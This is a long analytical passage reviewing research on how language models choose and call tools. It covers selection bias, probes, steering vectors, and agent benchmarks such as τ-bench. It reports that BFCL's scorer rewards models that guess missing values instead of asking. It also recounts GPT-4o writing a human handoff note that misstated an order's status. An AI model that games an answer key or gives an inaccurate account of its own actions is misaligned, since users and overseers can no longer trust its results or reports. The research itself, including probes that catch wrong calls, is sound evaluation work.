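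Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 2,124 requests with 1,419 tools, and counted a request as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 20.5 percent of requests before training, 36.2 percent after imitation and 41.5 percent after reinforcement learning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 37.6 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion parameters and no special training, reached 30.6 percent with the best of four prompting methods.

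The skill partly carried over to tools the models had not trained on. The 8-billion-parameter model beat Maverick's best result by 5 points on a collection of 11,474 mostly new tools and by 14 and 21 points on two sets of single-tool requests. On TaskBench, whose requests need several tools from other fields, Maverick scored higher, with 80.6 percent to the 8-billion-parameter model's 72.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that splitting a request into steps requires some knowledge of the field.

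Lengthening the shortlist helped up to 20 candidates, but 30 were no better, because extra tools also distract the model. Taking BM25's top result for each step did worse than letting the model choose.

The method assumes that each step needs exactly one tool and that no step depends on another's result. Zhou and colleagues also removed from the answer key any tools that nobody could identify from the request alone. This is fairer to the models, but it makes the test easier than real work.

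Anthropic reported results for its tool search in the November 2025 post that introduced programmatic tool calling. With tool search, Claude starts with a search tool and loads other schemas only when it needs them. In internal tests with large collections of MCP tools, tool search raised accuracy from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. So a shortlist can improve accuracy as well as save tokens, although the stronger model gained less.

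### When several tools do the same job

If a marketplace has five weather services that can all answer the same question, an exact-match test accepts only the ones in its answer key. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied which of several equivalent tools a model picks. The researchers assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools from RapidAPI, a real marketplace, and wrote 100 requests per group that all five could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool appeared once in each position.

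They measured bias as the distance from an even split:

```
bias = ½ × sum over the five tools of | share of choices − 0.2 |
```

If one tool gets 60 percent of the choices and the other four get 10 percent each, the bias is 0.4, because 40 percent of the choices would have to move to make the split even. Position bias uses the same formula, with list positions in place of tools.

| Model | Bias towards particular tools | Bias towards list positions | Average |
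|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

These biases are large. Most of the models average not far below 0.4, which is the average for a model that always picked the same tool (scoring 0.8 and 0) or always picked the first tool on the list (scoring 0 and 0.8).

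Within a group of tools, models usually either favored one particular tool or, where none stood out, tended to favor those near the top of the list. All of them strongly favored a single tool for converting addresses to coordinates. Five of the seven models, all except GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, largely favored the same tools, so a provider whose tool one model rarely picks may also lose business from most of the others.

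The description had more influence than the name. Replacing the descriptions and argument explanations with random text shifted 45 percent of Gemini's choices on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34 percent. In one group the swap reversed the two tools' popularity, but in another it had almost no effect. Changing names had smaller and less predictable effects, and changing only the argument explanations had the smallest effect.

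Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models prefer tools whose descriptions resemble the request. The evidence is moderate. The correlation between a tool's similarity to the request and its popularity was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which could easily be chance. Seven features together, including similarity, length and promotional wording, explained 14 percent of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices, about as much as seven random features would explain in a sample of 50 tools.

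Removing the meaning from names, descriptions and argument explanations made the choices less even, so part of the preference has some other source. One candidate is training data. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly described one rarely chosen tool. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent, mostly early in the training. Exposure can therefore increase a model's preference for a tool, but even this much text left the tool below an even share of 20 percent.

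Several things reduce the bias:

- Larger Qwen3 models were less biased than smaller ones.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 2 lowered GPT-3.5's average bias from about 0.35 to 0.285.
- Shuffling the list for each request spreads the benefit of a good position across tools, but does nothing about preferences for particular tools.
- A separate model can list every tool that fits, after which software picks one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the average bias from 0.380 to 0.094.

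The last method worked best. The filter, Qwen3-14B, almost never let an unsuitable tool through, although it missed about 11 percent of the suitable ones. The method needs an extra model call, and choosing at random makes sense only if the tools are equally good. Services that do the same job can differ in price, speed and reliability, and a user would then want the model to choose based on those differences rather than on wording or list position.

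### Right by the answer key, wrong for the task

Answer keys can be wrong. *ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 3,000 failures by 41 models and traced at least 10 percent to mistakes in the benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) had people read flagged trajectories from BFCL and three other benchmarks and judge whether the user got what they wanted. Liu and Han cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards, including BFCL V4, that found 18.5 percent disagreement between the automatic scorers and people.

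A bad call that passes is harder to notice. Suppose a user asks a model to buy shares but doesn't say in which company. The model should ask, but it could instead guess the company that appears most often in the answer keys. If the guess is right, the tool and arguments both match the key, so the comparison won't show that the model guessed.

Liu and Han found that BFCL's multi-turn test lets such guesses through. Of its 800 conversations, 400 have a turn where a necessary value or tool is missing. BFCL's instructions call for a question or a reply without a tool call on that turn, but the scorer skips it. The simulated user follows a fixed script, so it never answers questions and supplies the missing value or tool on the next turn whatever the model does. A model that asks again on a turn where the answer key contains a tool call fails the whole conversation.

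Each of these incomplete conversations has a matching version with nothing missing. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to check whether models tried to change something, such as placing an order, when they had the information and held back when they didn't. A model that always acted or always asked would score 50 percent. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the seven models, at 80.7 percent, but BFCL's official scoring ranked it sixth on the same incomplete conversations, at 32.7 percent. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got 52.5 percent under the official scoring.

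They then added one line to GPT-5.4's instructions, telling it to act without asking. When a turn had a missing value, the model tried to change something anyway 22.8 percent of the time, up from 11.4 percent. Its official score on the conversations with a missing value rose from 31.5 to 45.0 percent.

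## Experiments on whether a tool is needed, and what the model's internal state shows

In most tests of tool choice, the model is expected to call a tool. BFCL makes an exception for requests that none of the listed tools fits. A harder case is when a tool fits but the model could do without it, such as a search engine for finding the capital of France, which most models already know. No single answer key works for these cases, because one model may be able to answer a question from memory when another can't. Two studies from May 2026 therefore ran each model on the same items with and without the tool.

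### Need, utility and a budget

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate three things: whether the model needs help with an item, whether the tool would actually help, and whether the gain is worth the price. They score each answer between 0 and 1:

```
s0      = score without the tool
s1      = score when the harness forces a call
need    = yes if s0 is below a set standard, otherwise no
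utility = s1 − s0
```

Need limits utility. Since s1 is at most 1, utility is at most 1 − s0, which is how far the model falls short on its own. A model that scores 0.7 without the tool can gain at most 0.3. A model that scores 1 can gain nothing, so a call can only waste money or make the answer worse. But a model that needs help badly may still get none from the tool.

With a budget of K calls, the model gains the most by using the tool on up to K items with the largest positive utility. Suppose five questions have utilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.4. With a budget of two calls, the best total gain is 0.9. With no limit, the model should make three calls and gain 1.0. If it calls the tool for all five, the gain drops to 0.6.

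Whether a model needs a tool depends only on the model and the question, but the tool's utility also depends on what it returns and how the model uses the result, so utility is harder to predict. Toolformer's filter was an early measure of utility.

### Seven models with a search engine

Wu and colleagues tested the April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In the main task, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other things that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web. A model's score is the share of its claims that GPT-4o judged correct.

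Each model worked without a tool, then with a forced search, then free to choose whether to search. The search tool returned up to five titles and snippets from Google. For the hindsight column, Wu and colleagues took the better of the no-tool and forced-search scores on each item.

| Model | No tool | Forced search | Free choice | Items searched by choice | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
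| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

No model gained from being able to choose whether to search. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, searched for 30 percent of the items and did worse than if it had searched for all of them. Mistral never searched, though searching would have raised its score by 0.13. Three models searched for nearly every item, so they made little use of the choice. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the items, and its score did not change.

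The hindsight scores are somewhat too high as a target, because taking the better of two scores also picks up chance differences unrelated to the search. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran with some randomness. If a model had an 85 percent chance of getting each right-or-wrong item correct on each attempt, keeping the better of two attempts would give about 98 percent, even with no tool in either. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is therefore probably noise.

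For GPT-OSS-120B, Wu and colleagues sorted the scores into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 or more) bands. Without search, 350 items fell into the low or middle band, and searching moved 154 of them (44 percent) to a higher band. The other 150 items scored high without search, and searching moved 48 of them (32 percent) to a lower one.

One of the 48 was "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described a light, calming shade of blue and scored 1. The search results were all about football clubs, so with search the model wrote about Coventry City, whose nickname is the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58. The scoring also contributed to the drop, because a fact-checker can find more to reject in a paragraph full of founding dates, stadium names and match results than in a vague paragraph about a color.

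Some of the other losses may be due to chance. If a researcher selects items because they scored high once, the items' average score will tend to fall on any second attempt, with or without a search.

Results on the other tasks were more varied, and GPT-OSS-120B's choices were not always poor. On 500 questions from real users, such as how Walmart's 401(k) match works, it scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 when forced to search, and 0.57 when free to choose. On squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, a calculator raised its score from 0.11 to 1.00, and it chose the calculator 97 percent of the time.

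Forcing a model to call a calculator can lower its score, even though the calculator makes no arithmetic mistakes. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with very large numbers, forced calls lowered the scores of six of the seven models. Mistral's score fell from 0.52 to 0.28. The model still has to turn the problem into the right expression and then fit the result into its answer, and it can make a mistake in either step.

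### Spending a limited number of calls

Training can discourage needless calls by penalizing them in the reward. Wu and colleagues instead stated a price in the prompt. The model had $10,000 for 500 questions, and the prompt showed the price of a call, what the model had used so far and how many calls it had left. At $50 a call, it could afford 200. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. When the prompt left out the number of remaining calls and models had to work it out, every model failed to keep its searches under control.

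Wu and colleagues then used a probe, instead of the model, to decide whether a tool was needed. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states, and they trained theirs to predict need before the model answered. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random item that needs the tool higher than a random item that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On the three search tasks, the open models' probes scored from 0.50 to 0.88.

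With searches allowed on 40 percent of the items, letting the probe rather than the model choose those items raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on the main task from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma's from 0.67 to 0.71. However, the comparison favors the probe. When the models chose, the harness granted searches in order until the budget ran out. Both models requested searches for more than 90 percent of the items, so in effect they got searches for roughly the first 40 percent of the list. The probe could rank all 500 items before any searches were used, which a system that answers users one at a time cannot do.

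GPT-OSS-120B was already more selective about searching, and the probe did not help it in the same way. The probe and the model's own choices both scored 0.72 under the 40 percent limit, although the probe used more searches. Under a 20 percent limit, the model's own choices scored slightly higher (0.68 against 0.66).

Probes for utility were less reliable, and adding the tool's description to their input did not consistently help. This is unsurprising, because a hidden state from before the search can reflect what the model knows about Coventry City but not what Google will return.

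### Three kinds of need

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, took more control over the questions. They built a benchmark named When2Tool from small artificial tasks, each with a tool that can solve it. A model may need the tool for any of three reasons:

| Reason | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation is too large | 20 + 20 | Multiplying two 12-digit numbers |
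| The model may not know the fact | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented treaty |
| The procedure is too long to trace | The output of `print(2+3)` | The first free hour among 15 meetings |

The main test has 2,250 tasks, split equally among easy, medium and hard. Sun and colleagues ran six open models on it, from Qwen3-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B. Without tools, the models solved on average 69 percent of the easy tasks, 54 percent of the medium ones and 16 percent of the hard ones.

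When the models had tools but no instructions about when to use them, they called them freely. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, though it could solve about three quarters of such tasks alone. Sun and colleagues also cite Qwen3-1.7B, which made 864 calls on the same tasks, as a case of overuse. This example is weaker because Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37 percent of the easy tasks without tools, so it needed help with most of them.

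Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed how many calls several of them made. Qwen3-14B, for example, went from 2,211 calls to 2,175. Telling it that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly cut its calls to 1,020, but its accuracy fell from 93.7 to 77.3 percent.

Sun and colleagues express this trade as accuracy lost per call saved:

```
cost of a saved call = change in accuracy / calls saved per task
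```

Averaged over the six models, the "sparingly" prompt reduced tool calls by 0.55 per easy task and accuracy by 6.3 points, or about 11 points for each call avoided. On hard tasks, it reduced calls by 0.35 per task and accuracy by 11.1 points, or about 32 points for each call avoided. The prompt cut more calls on easy tasks, but it also removed many that the models needed.

Asking Qwen3-14B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting raised its accuracy from 77.3 to 85.5 percent under the "sparingly" prompt, with about the same number of calls. When asked to do the same, the two Llama models wrote that they would use a tool but never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent under otherwise neutral instructions.

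### Reading need and acting on it

Sun and colleagues then trained their own probes. They labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. After training on 900 tasks, they reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 on the 2,250 test tasks.

The researchers use the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe predicts that no tool is needed, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite of what the sentence says. A threshold on the probe's score controls how readily the method skips a call. The probe takes less than a millisecond to run.

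On average, the method made 38 percent fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The average covers very different results:

| Model | Default accuracy | Change with "sparingly" prompt | Change with probe | Calls saved with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | −18.0 points | +0.1 points | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | −18.5 points | −0.7 points | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | −16.3 points | −1.3 points | 45% |
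| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | −0.8 points | −4.0 points | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | +2.0 points | −9.8 points | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | +1.1 points | +5.2 points | 34% |

The prompt failed mainly on the three smaller Qwen models, where the probe was clearly better. On the other three models, the prompt did little or no harm and still saved 20 to 23 percent of the calls.

The probe also contributed little to Llama-3.3-70B's gain of 5.2 points. Sun and colleagues varied the threshold across its full range, which should have changed many of the opening sentences, but accuracy stayed between 88.3 and 89.2 percent and the number of tool calls hardly changed. The content of the opening sentence had little effect on the model, which seems to have benefited from having any opening sentence.

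A smaller set of 450 tasks required three consecutive steps, each using the previous answer. With the method, Llama-3.3-70B made 82 percent more tool calls and its accuracy rose from 62.4 to 80.3 percent, so it had been calling tools too rarely by default. Qwen3-1.7B made 93 percent fewer calls and its accuracy rose from 21.2 to 59.2 percent, so it had been calling them too often. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results over several thresholds.

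Sun and colleagues also tried Qwen3-4B on ordinary question sets, with a probe trained on part of each set. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from different pages, searches fell from 670 to 297 and accuracy rose from 36.4 to 39.2 percent. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut searches nearly as much, to 312, with 36.0 percent accuracy. The probe's accuracy advantage over that instruction is about three points, or eight answers out of 250.

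### Changing which tool the model picks

A probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the call changes too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, did this for the choice between tools. (This is a different team from the one behind *To Call or Not to Call*.)

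Their method needs only two or three example requests per tool:

1. Run each example through the model up to the point where it would write the tool's name, and record the hidden state.
2. Average the hidden states for each tool. The result is a tool vector.
3. To predict the tool for a new request, find the tool vector closest to the request's hidden state.
4. To switch the model from tool a to tool b, add the difference between their vectors to the hidden state:

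```
new state = old state + α × (vector of b − vector of a)
```

The main test used α = 0.7 and all 210 ordered pairs from a list of 15 tools, including `get_weather`, `translate` and `play_music`. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the change made the model name the chosen tool in 56 to 78 percent of pairs, compared with at most 1 percent without it. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three pairs.

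Many of the failures occur because the change at the model's last layer affects only the first token of the tool's name, and four of the 15 names begin with `get`. If the added vector switches a model from `translate` to the `get` group, it no longer influences which of the four names the model completes. The vector therefore can't switch a model between two `get` tools, which rules out 12 pairs. From each of the 11 other tools, it can switch the model to only one of the four, which rules out 33 more. Of the remaining 165 pairs, the three best models switched on 161 to 163.

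The method has a more basic limit with near-synonyms. It never switched the model between `send_email` and `send_message`, because their vectors are nearly parallel and subtracting one from the other leaves little to add. It therefore probably can't explain why models favor one of several equivalent tools, as Blankenstein and colleagues found they do. The method had similar problems with real web APIs from ToolBench, the collection behind ToolLLM. It usually led the model to the right field, such as finance, but to the right API in only 23 to 37 percent of pairs.

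Wu and colleagues tested whether the added vector works simply by raising the score of one word. For comparison, they built a second vector that does only that, using the weights the model uses to turn hidden states into tool names. At the last layer, the second vector worked at least as well as the original. In the middle layers of the three models they examined, the original switched more pairs. When they removed the part of the original that favors particular names, it kept 92 to 100 percent of its effect at the best middle layers and lost nearly all of it at the last layer. So part of the choice between tools takes place before the model selects a word.

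When the tool name is changed, the arguments often change to suit the new tool. Asked for Apple's stock price, an unaltered model passed the ticker `AAPL` to the stock tool, but when switched to the search tool it passed "Apple stock price". Some of the resulting calls made no sense, as when a model asked to set an alarm for seven was switched to the stock tool and looked up Apple's share price. Writing the new name into the reply by hand produced much the same arguments, so they seem to depend on the name and not on how it was changed. A mistaken choice of tool can therefore produce a call that looks correct.

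### Do models "already know"?

Sun and colleagues conclude from their probes that models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because the model computes its hidden state from the prompt, and a probe may only be detecting what is obvious from the prompt's wording.

As a control in the tool-vector study, Wu and colleagues gave only the request to BGE-small, a small program that turns text into vectors, without access to the language model or the list of tools. On BFCL, the request alone identified the right tool 81 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 82 percent for the hidden states of seven models. On MetaTool, a test with ten similar tools per request, the text alone gave 75 percent and the hidden states of three models gave 43 to 77 percent. Reading the hidden state therefore reveals hardly anything about which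 tool to use that the request doesn't. The evidence that the hidden state matters comes from experiments that change it.

That control does not directly test whether a probe can detect that the model needs a tool, but the same doubt applies here. When2Tool's hard tasks contain many visible signs of difficulty, such as 12-digit numbers, invented treaties and long lists of meetings. A program with no information about Qwen3-14B's abilities might still predict from these signs that the model will fail.

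Sun and colleagues made a partial check on Qwen3-4B. They trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones without using the model's own successes and failures. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 82.2 percent with the second probe and 84.8 percent with the original. Training on the model's own results therefore added two or three points, although the original probe also had more training examples. They acknowledge that this does not rule out reliance on surface clues.

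Questions from real users have fewer such clues, and probes do worse on them. Sun and colleagues applied their When2Tool probe to six ordinary question sets without retraining it, and its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80. In *To Call or Not to Call*, some probes were no better than chance.

The best evidence that hidden states do contain information about need beyond the question's wording also comes from *To Call or Not to Call*, which compares its probe with a text classifier given only the question. With about 350 searches each, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.78 when the probe chose which questions to search for and 0.71 when the classifier did. The probe also did better with other models. But the classifier was trained on only about 400 questions, and some of the probe's scores differ between the paper's tables, such as 0.79 in one and 0.69 in another for Llama 3.2 3B. Hidden states probably do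 contain some of this additional information, but it is unclear how much.

The gap between what the model "knows" and what it can say is also smaller than the title suggests. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and used the probability it gave to "No" in place of the probe's score. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for the probe. The probe had learned from 900 examples of where this model succeeds and fails, a record the model itself did not have.

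Training the model to act on this supposed knowledge was also difficult. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same 900 tasks, with direct answers where it had succeeded alone and tool calls where it had not. Accuracy rose from 89.2 to 91.3 percent, but calls per task also rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95, and reached 1.00 with 6,000 examples. A better training method might do more. A more informative experiment would use questions that one model can answer and a similar model cannot, and check whether each model's probe tracks that model's own abilities.

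### Detecting a wrong call

A probe that warns of mistakes can be useful whether or not the model "knows" anything. Wu and colleagues found that a model is more likely to pick the wrong tool when the request is almost equally close to two tool vectors, which can be measured before the model writes the call. On BFCL, this signal ranked wrong calls above right ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models. It did better than the model's confidence in the first token of the tool's name on three of them, but about as well as its confidence in the full name. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the estimates are rough.

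However, the tool vectors are a poor substitute for the model's own choice. In 20 simulated airline service tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's call with the tool whose vector was closest. The effect on the success rate ranged from a 30-point drop to a 5-point gain, depending on the model.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (August 2026), Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues ran 18 open models on 750 BFCL items each. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of every call and trained a probe on these states to separate correct calls from wrong ones. By then the model has already chosen its call, but the harness has not yet run it, so a wrong call, such as a mistaken refund, can still be stopped.

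Yeats and colleagues left out models that got 80 percent or less of their calls right. For most of the others, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers and tended to peak in the middle or later ones. It was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with around 8 billion. More accurate models of the same size did not have better probes, so larger models' advantage doesn't seem to come simply from making fewer mistakes.

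The probes are most useful for errors that ordinary software can't detect, such as a call with the wrong city in the right format. A harness can already reject an invented tool name or text where the schema requires a number. Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as wrong types and invented names. The AUROC was still above 0.75 for many models, which suggests that the probes detect something more general than the signs of one particular mistake.

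Each test set had only 225 calls, and since the models were more than 80 percent accurate, fewer than about 45 of those were wrong. The labels also come from BFCL's answer keys, which contain mistakes.

False alarms would be a problem in practice. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 might catch 80 percent of wrong calls while flagging a quarter of the correct ones. If 100 out of 1,000 calls are wrong, it flags 80 of them along with 225 correct calls, so about three out of four alarms are false. That may be acceptable before a large refund, where a person can check the call in a few seconds. An agent that makes hundreds of lookups would be interrupted constantly, mostly over correct calls.

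## Benchmarks of whole tasks with many tool calls

In a benchmark of whole tasks, the model works until it stops, usually over several tool calls, and software then checks the outcome. This tests what matters to the user, such as whether a shop made both of the exchanges a customer asked for, rather than the quality of each call.

### One customer, two exchanges

Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, released a test of this kind, *τ-bench*, in June 2024 (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It simulates a shop and an airline. The shop has 115 tasks, 15 tools and an invented database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Seven of the tools can change the database.

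In the first retail task, GPT-4 plays a customer named Yusuf Rossi. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, say that he wants to exchange the keyboard in his order for one with clicky switches, and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with colored lighting is available, he will take one with no lighting. He wants to settle everything in one go.

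The agent has the tool schemas and a policy document. According to the policy, it must verify who the customer is and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. It can exchange items from an order only once, so it has to collect all of them in a list first. With words in place of the ID numbers, the correct call is therefore:

```
exchange_delivered_order_items(
    order_id          = Yusuf's order,
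    item_ids          = [old keyboard, old thermostat],
    new_item_ids      = [clicky keyboard, Google Home thermostat],
    payment_method_id = his credit card)
```

GPT-4o correctly found Yusuf by his name and zip code, looked up the order and the keyboards in stock, and offered him two alternatives to the one he wanted. He chose the keyboard without lighting and confirmed. GPT-4o then exchanged only the keyboard, even though Yusuf had begun by asking about "a couple of exchanges". This changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

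When Yusuf brought up the thermostat, GPT-4o found the right replacement, got his confirmation again and made a second exchange call. The tool returned an error because the order no longer counted as delivered. GPT-4o passed the case to a human and wrote in a note that the order's status was "delivered", even though the result of its first exchange, still in its context, showed the new status.

Both exchange calls matched the schema and named the right items, so a test of single calls could easily have missed the mistake. τ-bench compares the final database with the one the correct solution would produce. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer asked for, such as a price. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The agent can look things up in any order and word its replies in any way.

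This scoring works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions to ensure this, then ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to find ambiguities. The scoring still misses some policy violations, such as when an agent makes the right exchange without asking for confirmation and scores 1.

### Eight attempts at the same task

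An agent that serves thousands of customers has to work consistently, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It is the counterpart of pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If a task has n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimates are:

```
pass^k = average over tasks of   C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = average over tasks of   1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
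```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at one task. Of the 70 ways to choose four attempts, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Since only two attempts failed, any four must include a success, so pass@4 is 1. pass@k suits tasks such as writing code, where tests can pick out an attempt that works, but not customer service, where a customer gets only one attempt.

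GPT-4o, the best model in the study, completed 61.2 percent of the retail tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25 percent. The agent ran at the least random setting, so much of the variation between attempts probably came from the customer's wording.

GPT-4o's pass^8 would be about 2 percent (0.61^8) if it had the same 61 percent chance on every task, and 61 percent if it always completed 61 percent of the tasks and never completed the others. The actual figure lies between these extremes because some tasks are much easier than others. For example, if the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time on a third of the tasks and 44 percent of the time on the rest, its average is 61 percent and its pass^8 is about 22 percent, nearly all of it from the easy third. Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them include a group of tasks that the agent completes almost every time.

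pass^8 describes eight customers with the same problem. If eight customers come with problems drawn at random, the chance that GPT-4o helps all of them is back to about 2 percent.

### How GPT-4o failed

Yao and colleagues read one GPT-4o trajectory for each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty had failed, four of them because of a typo or ambiguity in the customer's instructions, which the researchers then fixed. They sorted the other 36 into three groups:

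- **Wrong arguments or information (55 percent).** One customer wanted a less bright desk lamp, preferably with an AC adapter. Only one lamp in stock fitted, and GPT-4o failed to find it.
- **Wrong decisions (25 percent).** These include Yusuf's exchange, where the agent broke a rule or misunderstood how the shop works.
- **Unfinished requests (19 percent).** One customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all of his orders, and GPT-4o stopped after checking one.

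Another experiment removed the policy document to test how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's score on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent, so most of its successes there needed little more than common sense. The airline's rules are harder to guess, for example how many free bags each class of passenger gets, and removing them cut GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks from 33.2 to 10.8 percent. GPT-3.5 lost only about one point on those tasks, probably because it couldn't apply the rules even when it had them.

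Later in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher scores for their own models:

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 69.2% | 46.0% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 73.5% | 54.2% |

o1, the only reasoning model in the table, had its largest lead over GPT-4o on the airline tasks, where the rules are more complicated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, came within about four points of o1 on the retail tasks. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't show how often either model would succeed eight times in a row.

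In 2025, Sierra followed up with τ²-bench, which added a telecom help desk. The simulated customer there also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through some of the steps.

### What tools added

GAIA, released in November 2023, gave an early measure of how much tools help. Its questions are easy for people to understand, but answering them can require browsing the web, reading files and doing some calculation. On the easiest of its three levels, GPT-4 answered about 9 percent of the questions without tools and 30 percent with plugins chosen by a person. It answered none of the hardest questions either way. People got 92 percent right across all levels. A year later, Microsoft's Magentic-One, a team of agents built on GPT-4o and o1, reached 38 percent.

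In SWE-bench, each task is a reported problem in a real open-source program, and the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. In the original 2023 experiments, models read some of the program's files in the prompt and wrote a fix without running anything. The best, Claude 2, solved about 2 percent. By October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could open files, edit them and run commands, and it solved 49 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had confirmed were solvable. Tools don't explain the whole rise, because the model and the set of problems had also changed.

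Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 95.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity.

The fairest way to measure what tools add is to test the same model with and without them. Several companies do this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's release announcement, as reported in a comparison by Vellum, a software company.

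| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |

The gain tends to be smaller for models that score higher without tools, partly because they have fewer wrong answers to correct. A search can also turn up the test's answers, so Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test, had another model check the transcripts for leaks, and marked the confirmed cases wrong.

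Tools matter much more on some other tasks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 Python and a tool for cropping images on several tests of visual work:

| Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD (writing code that reproduces a 3D part) | 0.379 | 0.650 |
| GDP.pdf (questions about dense professional documents) | 72.7% | 87.6% |
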